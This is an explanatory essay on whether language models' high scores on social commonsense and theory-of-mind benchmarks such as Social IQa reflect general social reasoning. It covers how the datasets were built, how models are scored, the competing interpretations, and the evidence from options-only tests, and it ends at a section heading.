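# Do high scores on social commonsense benchmarks show general social reasoning in language models?

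## What social commonsense benchmarks ask and how models are scored

Social commonsense benchmarks are sets of questions about everyday dealings between people. Each item describes a situation in a sentence or two, followed by a question about why someone acted as they did, what they will do next or how the others will feel. Researchers use these questions to measure how well language models, programs that learn to predict words from very large amounts of text, can infer people's motives, needs, reactions and likely next actions. This is called social commonsense reasoning. It overlaps with what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to others and use them to predict behaviour.

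Language models now score well on many of these benchmarks, but researchers disagree about what the scores mean. A high score might reflect reasoning that applies to any question about people, or learned patterns that work only for one dataset and one kind of question. Much of the dispute concerns how people wrote the test questions and how researchers convert a model's output into a percentage.

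The central benchmark is Social IQa, which *SOCIAL IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) presented as the first large one of its kind. In one item, Tracy "accidentally pressed upon Austin" in a small elevator, and the moment is awkward. The question is why Tracy did it, and the options are to get very close to Austin, to squeeze into the elevator, or to get flirty with Austin. The correct answer is to squeeze into the elevator. The sentence doesn't mention a lack of room, so a reader has to infer it from knowing how small elevators fill up. The word "accidentally" also counts against the other two options, which would make the contact deliberate.

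### Building Social IQa

Sap and colleagues started from ATOMIC, a knowledge graph, which is a database of items linked by labelled relations. ATOMIC covers about 24,000 short events with placeholders for the people, such as PersonX spilling something all over the floor. Nine kinds of inference connect each event to its causes and to its effects on the person who acts and on everyone else. If PersonX pays for something of PersonY's, the graph may record that PersonX is generous.

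Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rewrote each event as an ordinary sentence with names, such as "Alex spilled food all over the floor." In the next task, workers saw one of these sentences and a template question based on one of the nine kinds of inference. They expanded the sentence into a fuller context (Alex had just prepared the food, and it made a huge mess), edited the question if it was too vague, and wrote two correct answers. For "What will Alex want to do next?" one correct answer is "mop up".

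The same workers wrote two of the wrong answers by hand, with instructions to make them subtly wrong while matching the correct answers in topic, length and style. But people who invent wrong answers tend to use negations or actions that sound unpleasant, and a model can learn to spot these patterns without understanding the situation.

Sap and colleagues therefore collected two more wrong answers by what they call question-switching. A worker saw the same context with a different question and answered that question correctly. Asked what Alex needed to do before the spill, workers wrote "have slippery hands" and "get ready to eat". These answers make sense for that question but are wrong when the question is what Alex will want to do next. Because the workers were trying to answer correctly, their answers should be similar in style to the right answers. Sap and colleagues checked this with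 a word list that rates how positive, intense and dominant each word is. The question-switched answers differed much less from the correct ones on these ratings than the handwritten wrong answers did.

The method also requires attention to the question, since an option can fit the story perfectly and still concern the wrong moment or the wrong person. But grammar alone can sometimes rule out a wrong option. In another published item, Kai has just bought something on Amazon, and the question is what Kai will want to do next. One wrong option is "wanted to save money on shipping", and its past tense shows that it answers a different question.

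For each item, Sap and colleagues drew one of the correct answers at random and kept the two of the four wrong answers that followed least from it. Three workers then answered each training item. Five workers answered the evaluation items in a second round, and the researchers threw out any item without a majority. They also used a classifier to remove some evaluation items that were easy to solve from style. The answers that the benchmark counts as correct are therefore the ones that most of a handful of crowdworkers chose.

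The resulting dataset has 37,588 items with three answer options each. Of these, 33,410 are for training, 1,954 are in a development set for tuning and checking models, and 2,224 are in a test set whose answers are not public. All items based on the same ATOMIC event are in the same set, so a model trained on questions about Alex's spill is not tested on that event. Contexts average about 14 words or word pieces, and answers average fewer than four. Sap and colleagues sort the questions into six types.

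| Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | What will Kai want to do next? | 29% |
| Reactions | How would Robin feel afterwards? | 21% |
| Descriptions | How would you describe Alex? | 15% |
| Motivations | Why did Sydney do this? | 12% |
| Needs and effects | What does Remy need to do before this? What will happen to Sasha? | 23% together |

### From answers to a percentage

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's choice matches the answer key. Random guessing gives 33.3%. Evaluations differ in how they obtain the model's choice.

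Sap and colleagues tested BERT, a language model from Google, by joining the context, the question and one option into a single text and feeding it through the network. The network turns the text into a list of numbers $h$, and a small additional layer reduces that list to one score:

$$l = W_2 \tanh(W_1 h + b_1)$$

Training sets the values of $W_1$, $W_2$ and $b_1$. The procedure runs once for each option, and a softmax function converts the three scores into probabilities that add up to one:

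$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{e^{l_1} + e^{l_2} + e^{l_3}}$$

If the options in the elevator item got scores of 1.2, 2.0 and 0.3, their probabilities would be about 28%, 61% and 11%, and the model's answer would be "squeeze into the elevator". That answer is correct, so the item would get full credit, the same as if its probability were 99%.

Models that generate text can be scored without an extra layer. One method is to compute the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the context and question, and take the most probable option as its answer. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) does this for Social IQa and divides by the option's length, because every additional word lowers an option's probability, which would put long answers at a disadvantage. Another method is to let the model write a reply and match it to an option.

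Such choices can change a score greatly. In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored 56% on the whole development set. They compared this with the 19% that Shapira and colleagues had obtained for GPT-3 on 400 items. A score so far below chance is probably due more to how the testers phrased the prompt or read the replies, or to a different version of the model, than to social reasoning.

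A single percentage also doesn't show which questions a model fails. Descriptions, which test whether a model can infer someone's character from their behaviour, make up 15% of the items. A model that guessed on all of them and answered everything else correctly would get a third of its guesses right and score 90%, despite being unable to make these inferences.

### Tests of who knows what

Much of the recent evidence comes from a different kind of benchmark, modeled on the false-belief task. In this task, a character in a story believes something untrue, and the reader must say what that character thinks or will do. In the classic version from developmental psychology, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The correct answer is that Sally will look in the basket, because she did not see Anne move the marble.

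*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the benchmarks that grew from this test and sorts their questions by order, the number of nested mental states a reader has to track. A question about where the marble really is has order zero. A question about where Sally will look is first-order, and one about where Anne thinks Sally will look is second-order. Four of the benchmarks recur in the debate, and the cases below are invented to show their formats.

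ToMi consists of stories that a program generates from templates, in which objects are moved and irrelevant characters appear. Each story comes with questions about memory, reality, and first- and second-order beliefs. A typical question is where Sally will look for the marble. The paper that introduced ToMi also proposed a stricter measure, story accuracy, which credits a story only if the model answers every question about it correctly.

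Hi-ToM uses similar generated stories, with one question at each order up to the fourth. To answer the fourth-order question, a reader might have to work out where Carla thinks Ben thinks Anne thinks Sally will look for the marble.

FANToM replaces the narratives with conversations written by a language model, on subjects such as pets. Two friends might choose a name for a puppy while a third is out of the room. The model being tested has to list all the characters who know the name, or say what the absent friend believes.

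OpenToM gives its characters personalities and intentions. For example, Amy, who can't stand clutter, might move Sam's hat to the attic while he is out. The questions cover where Sam thinks the hat is and how he would feel about what she did, which brings OpenToM closest to Social IQa.

Apart from those questions about feelings, the four benchmarks mostly test whether a model can track who knows what. A careful reader can work out the answers from the text by keeping track of who was present when. Social IQa's questions about motives and reactions can't be answered from the text alone. The text doesn't rule out that Tracy wanted to get close to Austin, for example, but the intended answer is the most likely one given how people generally behave, which the reader has to know already. A model might be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other, so we can't infer its performance on Social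 IQa from its ToMi result alone.

### Fine-tuned and zero-shot scores

Studies report two kinds of score, fine-tuned and zero-shot, which measure different things. Developers first pre-train a model on a large body of text without human labels, typically by hiding words and having the model predict them (Bhargava and Ng, 2022, *Commonsense Knowledge Reasoning and Generation with Pre-trained Language Models*). They may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. A Social IQa score is fine-tuned if the model was trained on the benchmark's own training items, and zero-shot if the model answered the test questions without that training and without worked examples in the prompt.

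The training and test items came from the same workers, templates and question-switching procedure, so the test is in-distribution. (An out-of-distribution test draws its items from a different source than the training items.) A fine-tuned model can learn any regularities that procedure left in the items, even if they have nothing to do with people. A zero-shot model gets no such fine-tuning, but its training data may still contain test items or close copies of them, which is called contamination. Social IQa's development set has been public since 2019, and copies of it may be in the text used to train later models.

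Scores of fine-tuned models rose quickly. The best model that Sap and colleagues tested, BERT-large, reached 64.5% on the test set, about 20 points below the score of a sample of people. They estimated, from how its accuracy grew with more training items, that it would need nearly a million to get past 80%.

Larger models reached that level much sooner. Kejriwal and Shen (2020), in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, found a top score of 83.2% on the public leaderboard in late August 2020. They attribute it to a system built on RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. But the entry was very likely UNICORN, because four of the five leaderboard figures they list, including this one, are identical to those Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) report for that model in *UNICORN on RAINBOW*.

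UNICORN starts from the largest version of Google's T5 model, which has 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with 340 million in BERT-large. Lourie and colleagues trained it on six commonsense datasets together and then on Social IQa alone. UNICORN's advantage over BERT-large probably comes mostly from its size. In their experiments with a T5 of 770 million parameters, training first on the other five datasets raised development-set accuracy only from 73.8% to 75.5%.

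When chat models arrived after 2020, researchers mostly switched from fine-tuning to prompting. Mousavi and colleagues prompted five models on the full development set. One of the models, OpenAI's o1-preview, is an early reasoning model, meaning a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought, the intermediate steps before its final answer.

| Model | How tested | Items | Accuracy | Source |
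|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | fine-tuned | test | 64.5% | Sap and colleagues |
| T5, 770 million parameters | fine-tuned | development | 73.8% | Lourie and colleagues |
| UNICORN | fine-tuned | test | 83.2% | Lourie and colleagues |
| GPT-3 | prompted | development | 56% | Mousavi and colleagues |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | prompted | development | 71% | Mousavi and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | prompted | development | 71% | Mousavi and colleagues |
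| GPT-4 | prompted | development | 81% | Mousavi and colleagues |
| o1-preview | prompted | development | 80% | Mousavi and colleagues |

With 1,954 items, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the gap between GPT-4 and o1-preview means little. Long chains of thought brought no visible gain here, although they do in mathematics. GPT-4 and UNICORN also have almost the same score, even though UNICORN was fine-tuned on 33,410 practice questions.

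Fewer social commonsense scores are available for models from 2025 and 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers a family of open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) that can reason at length before answering. Its tables include results for mathematics, programming, science questions, tool use and long documents, but not for Social IQa. This is only one laboratory's report, and others may still include Social IQa in theirs.

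Researchers still use Social IQa outside product launches. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) includes it among 17 accuracy-scored tasks. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a comparison of open models such as OLMo, Pythia and Mistral. Gevers and Daelemans run it on 23 open-weight models, the newest from 2024. The most recent reasoning model with a Social IQa accuracy in any of these works is o1-preview. We can only extrapolate how today's reasoning models would do, though it would be surprising if they did worse.

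### Three separate failings

Critics who doubt that high scores reflect social reasoning have at least three different complaints, and they are easy to run together.

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on a dataset without the reasoning the dataset is meant to test. Always picking the longest option would be one, but it would help little on Social IQa, where correct and incorrect answers have nearly the same average length. Sap and colleagues suspected that BERT-large was matching words that tend to occur together. In one item, Remy is checking into a hotel, and the question is what Remy will want to do next. BERT-large chose "arrive at a hotel". The usual way to look for shortcuts is a partial-input test, which gives the model only part of an item, such as the options without the situation. BERT-large still scored above chance on this kind of test.

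A model is brittle if it stops answering correctly after changes that should not make the problem harder for someone who understands it. For example, it might explain Tracy's behaviour correctly but fail when Tracy is renamed Priya or "elevator" is replaced with "lift". Researchers test for brittleness with perturbations, which are controlled changes to an item that either preserve the right answer or change it in a known way.

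Question-specific reasoning works for one type or format of question but does not carry over to other questions about the same situation. For example, a model might explain why Tracy pressed against Austin but give no sensible answer about how Austin felt. Or it might pick the right option from three but be unable to give the reason in its own words. Testers can detect this only by asking several questions about one situation and comparing the answers.

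A model can have any one of these failings without the others. A model that always picks the longest option would give the same answers after the names are changed, so it would look robust to renaming. Another model could infer motives from the whole situation, without shortcuts and regardless of wording, yet fail on questions about feelings. And a model that reasons soundly about most stories might make mistakes when a name is unfamiliar. A partial-input test therefore cannot rule out brittleness, and a model whose answers stay the same however the situation is reworded may still be using only the answer options.

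## Three views of what a high score means

At least three views are consistent with a score like GPT-4's 81% on Social IQa. The pattern view is that the model has mostly learned regularities of the dataset and of similar texts. The ability view is that the model can work out, imperfectly, what people think, want and feel, and that its mistakes are lapses in using that ability. The measurement view is that we can't tell from the score which of the other two is true.

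Most of the arguments come from research on theory-of-mind tests, so applying them to Social IQa requires an extra inference. The camps also overlap. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) defends the pattern view, but Ullman also co-wrote *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), which makes a case for the measurement view.

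### The pattern view

In a story from *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate", the correct answer, a 99% probability of completing the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability.

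Ullman's argument runs roughly like this:

1. A reader who understands beliefs will cope with a small change that leaves the principle of the story intact, such as a transparent bag.
2. GPT-3.5 answered the standard stories correctly and failed on the changed ones.
3. A model that had only picked up how such stories usually go, with a character who is wrong about something, would do the same.
4. Its correct answers to the standard stories are therefore poor evidence that it reasons about beliefs.

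Ullman proposes that outlying failures should outweigh average success. For example, a machine might get 100 simple multiplications right, such as 5 × 5, and then fail completely on 213 × 261. Its average would be above 99%, but the one failure would suggest that it had memorised answers and never learned a procedure that works for any numbers.

The rule makes sense when we compare how likely each result is from a model with the ability and from one that relies on patterns. In an invented example, the model with the ability gets 95% of altered stories right, the model that relies on patterns gets 30%, and both get nearly all the standard stories right. Even a hundred correct answers to standard stories would hardly distinguish the two. But a wrong answer to an altered story is 14 times as likely from the model that relies on patterns (70% against 5%).

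This depends heavily on the 5%, since the ratio would drop below two if competent readers failed on 40% of the altered stories. In Ullman's own example, most adults know how to multiply but would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. The rule needs evidence that the altered items are easy for someone with the ability. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave alterations like Ullman's to 757 people, who also failed on half of them. Hu and colleagues add that the models still did significantly worse than the people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated picture of human competence.

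Ullman also argues that we should start with a strong presumption that a model has not developed theory of mind, instead of treating the two possibilities as equally likely. Ullman's reason is that people see faces in clouds and attribute moods to the wind, so they are likely to see a mind in a fluent machine too.

Shapira and colleagues tested models on a wide range of theory-of-mind tasks in 2023 and attributed the successes to shallow heuristics rather than general social reasoning. Their paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around it. *ToMBench* (2024) uses the same name for models that rely on such shortcuts.

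Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, describe the learned habit more exactly. They trained a small model until it got over 90% of FANToM's yes/no questions right, yet it became no better at listing which characters knew something in the same conversations. Someone who follows a conversation $c$ forms one picture of who knows what, $m(c)$, and can consult it for any question $q$:

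$$\text{answer} = g(m(c), q)$$

Sarangi and Salam think their model learned a fixed mapping from context and question type to answer, which amounts to a separate rule for each type of question:

$$\text{answer} = h_q(c)$$

Nothing connects the rule for yes/no questions with the rule for lists, so training one doesn't improve the other. This reasoning is purely question-specific. Sarangi and Salam limit their conclusion to small models, and theirs had 7 billion parameters.

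For Social IQa, the equivalent would be a model that has separately learned what correct answers tend to look like for "What will Alex want to do next?" and for "How would you describe Alex?" It could score well on both kinds of question without connecting Alex's character to what Alex does.

### The ability view

Kosinski argues that theory of mind may emerge in language models as a by-product of learning language. Human writing is full of people who believe, want and feel different things. A model that keeps track of these differences should predict such writing better than one that doesn't, and training rewards better prediction. Kosinski points to precedents, such as image models that learned to count although nobody had trained them to. There is a similar link in people, since children with very little exposure to language acquire theory of mind late.

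In an interview with PsyPost (2025), Kosinski went further, saying that a model must represent psychological processes such as reasoning and emotion in order to predict what people write. This is too strong, because there may be other ways to predict the same words. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out that people with a theory of mind wrote the training text and rated the models' replies. A model may therefore be able to pass a test by recognising patterns that those people's reasoning left in the material. Pang and colleagues cite Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology that behaviour should be explained by simpler mental faculties where possible. They admit that the rule may lack justification, and they don't deny that models could have theory of mind, but they argue that success on isolated tasks is too little evidence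 for it.

Kosinski designed his tests to rule out some of the simpler explanations. Each of the 40 tasks had eight scenarios: a false-belief story, three controls in which the character's belief is true, and a reversed version of all four. In the reversed popcorn story, the bag holds chocolate and the label says "popcorn". Each scenario came with one prompt about the facts and one about the character's belief, and a model had to get all 16 right to solve the task. A model that guessed between two words each time would solve about one task in 65,000. A model that assumed the character was always wrong would fail the controls, and one that always repeated the label would fail the control in which Sam has already looked inside the bag.

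The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds did in earlier studies. GPT-3.5 solved 20%, and the older models solved none.

Kosinski added the controls after criticism of the first version. One of them closely resembles one of Ullman's changes, in which someone Sam trusts tells her to ignore the label. GPT-3.5 failed Ullman's story, while GPT-4 passed the similar control, answering "popcorn" in 99.6% of 1,000 runs. Kosinski also complains, in a passage that *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes, that Ullman altered only two of the 40 tasks. That is a fair point about how common the failures were, but it doesn't answer the multiplication example, in which a single failure is enough. None of Kosinski's three controls for the bag stories uses a transparent container.

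Kosinski then argues that either the standard tests are valid and models that pass them have theory of mind, or the models don't have it and psychologists have to reconsider their tests. Ullman rejects both options. He argues that we can trust a test for children and still doubt that a machine that passes it has theory of mind, because we also know something about how each arrives at its answers. For example, we can ignore a recording that wishes us a nice day when a detector triggers it, although it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same words.

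#### Competence and performance

People who think the ability is real have to explain the models' mistakes, and they can do so with a distinction from linguistics between competence and performance. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines. Competence is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states behind a capacity, and performance is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. For example, babies apparently expect unsupported objects to fall, since in experiments they stare longer at an object that floats than at one resting on a surface. They still drop their toys because they can't control their hands well.

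Researchers can also use the distinction to confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers don't learn to talk, but this might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. To remove that obstacle, researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone writes mainly about image recognition, but the same test applies to social reasoning. Before we call a mistake a lapse, we should identify the obstacle, remove it and see whether the right answer appears.

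Strachan and colleagues did this with a test of faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no. GPT-4 scored well below people on this test, mostly because it replied that the story didn't give enough information. It might have been unable to infer what Lisa knew, unable to choose between several explanations, or too cautious to commit to an answer. So the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't, and GPT-4 then answered every item correctly.

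The correct answer on the original test was always that the speaker didn't know, so a model with a habit of giving that answer would also have got every item right. To check for this, Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker knew, suggested that they didn't, or suggested neither. GPT-4's answers shifted in both directions, as people's did, so it had an ability that its low score on the original test didn't reflect. The answers of LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, didn't differ between the version that suggested knowledge and the neutral one. This model had beaten people on the original test, probably because it tended to attribute ignorance.

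The same researchers found that GPT-4 performed at or above human level on tests involving false beliefs, irony, hints and stories about misdirection. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* that GPT-4 matched adults on questions about nested mental states and outscored them on sixth-order questions, which have six levels of nesting.

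#### What counts as having the ability

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, follow Alan Turing in saying that a model has a skill if it acts as if it does. They set aside whether anything in the machine resembles human experience. Failures still matter under this definition, because a model that answers one story correctly but fails on a slight variation isn't acting as if it had the skill. The open question is how wide a range of situations the model can handle. They found recent reasoning models more robust to altered stories, but they think the models got better at finding the correct solution without acquiring a new kind of theory-of-mind reasoning.

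It's harder to say which failures are lapses in social reasoning and which have other causes. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) trace failures on the transparent-bag task to models not making the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), spelling out such implications removes many of the errors. Knowing that people usually know what they can see is part of understanding people. This failure therefore counts against the ability view if social reasoning is supposed to work in any everyday situation, though a defender of that view can say that the model reasons well about beliefs and only overlooks a fact about transparent materials.

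### The measurement view

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, object to the benchmarks themselves, however well models do on them. Their argument is about what testers take for granted with people:

1. Most theory-of-mind tests ask for a prediction, such as where Sally will look for her marble.
2. A person who can predict what others will do normally uses that prediction when deciding what to do. Testers can therefore treat the answer as a sign of a more general skill.
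3. Language models don't reliably apply one consistent reasoning process in this way. What they predict, or give as their reasons, may have little to do with what they do.
4. A high score therefore shows that a model can answer questions about people, and leaves open whether it can deal with them.

Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. They define a measure for each. Literal theory of mind is good when the following loss is small:

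$$L_{\text{literal}} = D\big(\phi(a_1, \dots, a_T),\ \phi(\hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_T)\big)$$

Here $a_1, \dots, a_T$ are the other person's actions over $T$ steps and $\hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_T$ are the model's predictions. The function $\phi$ turns actions into whatever the test is about, which may be the actions themselves or the beliefs and feelings behind them. $D$ measures how far apart the two results are. In the simplest case, $D$ is the percentage of actions the model predicted wrongly.

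The measure for functional theory of mind is regret, the reward that a model misses by not responding in the best way to this particular partner:

$$\Delta_{\text{functional}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t)$$

The model receives reward $r_t$ at step $t$, and the best possible response would have earned $r_t^{*}$.

In 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent who always plays Rock, a model might predict every move correctly after the first round, so its literal error would be about 1%. If it still played Rock, Paper and Scissors equally often, its wins and losses would cancel out. With one point for a win and minus one for a loss, always playing Paper would have scored 100 points, so the model's regret would be about 100. Playing all three equally is the safest choice against an unknown opponent, but it doesn't use the model's predictions about this one. Riemer and colleagues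 saw roughly this pattern in several open models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a gap between knowing and doing.

By this definition, Social IQa tests only literal theory of mind. A model has to explain why Tracy pressed against Austin in the elevator, but it doesn't have to decide what to say to either of them. Riemer and colleagues accept that literal theory of mind may be enough when people want insight from a model and make the decisions themselves.

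Functional tests can also be hard to interpret. Some of the models in these experiments chose badly even when the prompt gave them the opponent's next move, and Riemer and colleagues suspect that long records of past rounds caused much of the trouble. A model that can't respond well to a move it already knows is failing to choose well, so we can't use its regret to measure how well it understands the opponent. Firestone's distinction between competence and performance applies here too.

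#### Matching behaviour or matching computation

Hu and colleagues think the dispute persists partly because researchers mean different things when they say a model has theory of mind. Some mean that it infers the same mental state from an action as a person would (behaviour-matching), and others mean that it does so by the same process (computation-matching). Most claims that models have theory of mind rest on matching behaviour, while most of the sceptical studies test whether the computation is like ours, so both sides could be right about what they measured.

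The elevator question shows how the two can come apart. In one classic account, people have a rough theory of how mental states cause actions and run it backwards. Psychologists often write this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{motive} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{motive}) \times P(\text{motive})$$

A reader who works this way considers how common each motive is and how likely it is to lead to what happened. Few people want to press up against someone in an elevator, and someone who did would hardly do it "accidentally". Wanting to get into a small elevator is common and easily leads to such an accident, so the reader chooses "squeeze into the elevator". A model that merely associates small elevators with squeezing would choose the same option and score the same.

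Hu and colleagues illustrate the argument with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on the forehead looks in a mirror. Touching their own forehead counts as a sign of self-recognition. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this wouldn't show that it recognised itself, or that the test is useless for children. Different processes can produce the same answers on a limited set of questions, so the answers alone don't identify the process.

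A score can also overstate or understate a model's social reasoning. In one of their examples, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while she is away. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because that's where forks usually are. Developers might also update a model after someone publishes its failures, which would fix those items without changing how it reasons. But a model might fail because a story is long, has many characters or requires some physics, even if it reasons well about beliefs.

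Hu and colleagues want to address the question with tests that keep the principle and change the situation. For example, a model might learn from scenes in which someone saves effort by crossing a bridge over a pit, and then be tested on a scene in which the easiest route is through a hole in a barrier. They also recommend testing open models that their developers can't keep changing, and checking separately whether a model can handle the other demands of a task.

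Hu and colleagues would repair the benchmarks differently from Riemer and colleagues. Riemer and colleagues think it doesn't matter in practice whether a model explicitly represents someone else's mind, as long as it adapts well. Hu and colleagues care most about the process inside the model. But behaviour can tell us something about that process if the tests are varied enough, because a table of memorised answers needs a new entry for every new question, while a general procedure doesn't. The measurement view is therefore a strong objection to relying on a single score, but a weaker objection to relying on results from many kinds of test.

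### What each view predicts

Proponents of the ability view could explain every failure as a lapse, and proponents of the pattern view could explain every success as one more pattern, so that no result would count against either view. Ullman allows that one could remain sceptical even of a future model that passed the classic tests and many variations. To make the views testable, proponents of the ability view have to specify which obstacle causes a failure, and proponents of the pattern view have to specify which pattern produces a success and where it should stop working.

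The answer may also depend on the model. BERT-large, fine-tuned on Social IQa in 2019, could have relied on patterns even if a current reasoning model does not. The failures Ullman reported came from GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 passed a control much like one of the tasks GPT-3.5 failed.

The views part on six factual questions. The predictions below follow from the arguments above, although their authors haven't stated all of them.

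| Question | Pattern view | Ability view | Measurement view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can models answer without reading the situation? | Yes, well above chance | Only a little; the situation adds a lot | If they can, the test is faulty, whatever else the model can do |
| Does training on one benchmark carry over to others? | Hardly at all | Yes, where the benchmarks need the same ability | Transfer is informative only if the principle stays and the situation changes |
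| Do models answer different questions about one situation consistently? | Only for familiar types of question | Mostly, with occasional lapses | Often not, and good predictions need not lead to good actions |
| Do small changes to a story break the answers? | Yes, and the wrong answers fit the familiar story | Sometimes, but removing the obstacle restores the right answer | Failures are ambiguous until testers rule out other difficulties |
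| Do models do as well on questions they cannot have seen? | No, scores fall sharply | Yes, or nearly | Perhaps, if the new questions have the old format |
| What happens where the answer key is wrong? | Models trained on the dataset tend to agree with the key | Models tend to choose the better answer and lose the point | The score stops measuring social reasoning on those items |

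## Can the questions be answered without reading the situation?

A model that can answer questions about people without reading what those people did may not be reasoning about them at all. Researchers check for this with partial-input tests. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Choose a part of each item to keep, such as the answer options.
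2. Delete everything else from the training items and the test items.
3. Train a new model on the shortened training items.
4. Test it on the shortened test items.

Training a model on the questions with the situation removed gives it a good chance of finding any pattern that links the remaining text to the right answers. A zero-shot version of the test leaves the situation out of the prompt without training the model. The model has to guess from what it already knows, so it can miss patterns specific to the dataset.

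### Social IQa from the options alone

Sap and colleagues removed the situation, the question or both from BERT-large's input and measured its accuracy on Social IQa's development set.

| What BERT-large saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Situation, question and options | 66.0% |
| Question and options | 52.7% |
| Situation and options | 52.1% |
| Options only | 45.5% |
| (Random guessing) | 33.3% |

They took this as confirmation that the model needs both the situation and the question. It does need both to reach 66%, but it also scored 12 points above chance with neither, which is far too much to be luck on 1,954 items. We can express this as a share of the model's whole gain over guessing:

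$$\frac{45.5 - 33.3}{66.0 - 33.3} \approx 0.37$$

So about 37% of what BERT-large gained over guessing was available from the options alone.

The other rows show how much the model gained from combining the question and the situation. Adding only the question to the options raises the score by 7.2 points, and adding only the situation raises it by 6.6. Adding both raises it by 20.5, which is 6.7 more than the two separate gains combined. Those 6.7 points, about a fifth of the total gain, depend on reading the question in light of the situation. This probably understates the social reasoning involved, because the situation can be enough by itself. If Alex has spilled food everywhere, "mop up" looks like a good answer to almost any question about what comes next.

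A model could beat chance from the three short answers alone by using general knowledge of how people live. In one item, the options are to go to bed, to go to the pool and to go to work. Going to work is a reasonable guess because people do it so often, and it is the right answer (Sydney has just got up and dressed). A fine-tuned model can also learn the crowdworkers' habits in inventing wrong answers.

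Without the situation, a model that has never trained on Social IQa can only guess from what it knows about what people usually do. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, by taking the option it rated as the most probable text. Gopher got 36.3% right from the options alone and 50.2% with the situation and question. Its knowledge of what people usually do therefore added about three points to the 33.3% expected by chance, which suggests that most of BERT-large's 12 points came from regularities in the training items. The comparison is rough because the two models are very different and Gopher scored each option separately, so it couldn't use the fact that one option differed from the other two.

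Hoffmann and colleagues also tested five smaller models from the same family. On Social IQa, the options-only score stayed between 35.5% and 36.9% at every size, while the score on complete items rose from 42.0% to 50.2%. The larger models thus made better use of the situation and question. But on HellaSwag, where a model chooses how a described scene continues, the options-only score rose from 25.8% to 57.0%, so part of the larger models' apparent gain in common sense was better guessing from the options.

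Some other commonsense benchmarks are much easier than Social IQa to answer without the situation, and others are much harder. In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco et al. (2021) retrained models on parts of the items from four benchmarks, not including Social IQa. On PIQA, which asks for the better of two ways to do a practical task, RoBERTa scored 73.5% without the task and 79.5% with it. On CommonsenseQA, a set of general everyday questions, it fell to about chance when given only the answer options. Branco et al. looked for words that gave away the answer and for answer positions that were correct too often, but found nothing strong enough to explain the high scores.

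| Benchmark | Model | Guessing | Options only | Everything | Share of gain from options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 20% | 21.8% | 73.8% | 3% |
| Social IQa | Gopher, zero-shot | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% | 18% |
| Social IQa | BERT-large, fine-tuned | 33.3% | 45.5% | 66.0% | 37% |
| HellaSwag | Gopher, zero-shot | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% | 59% |
| PIQA | Gopher, zero-shot | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% | 76% |
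| PIQA | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 50% | 73.5% | 79.5% | 80% |

### Social-IQ, where the options gave everything away

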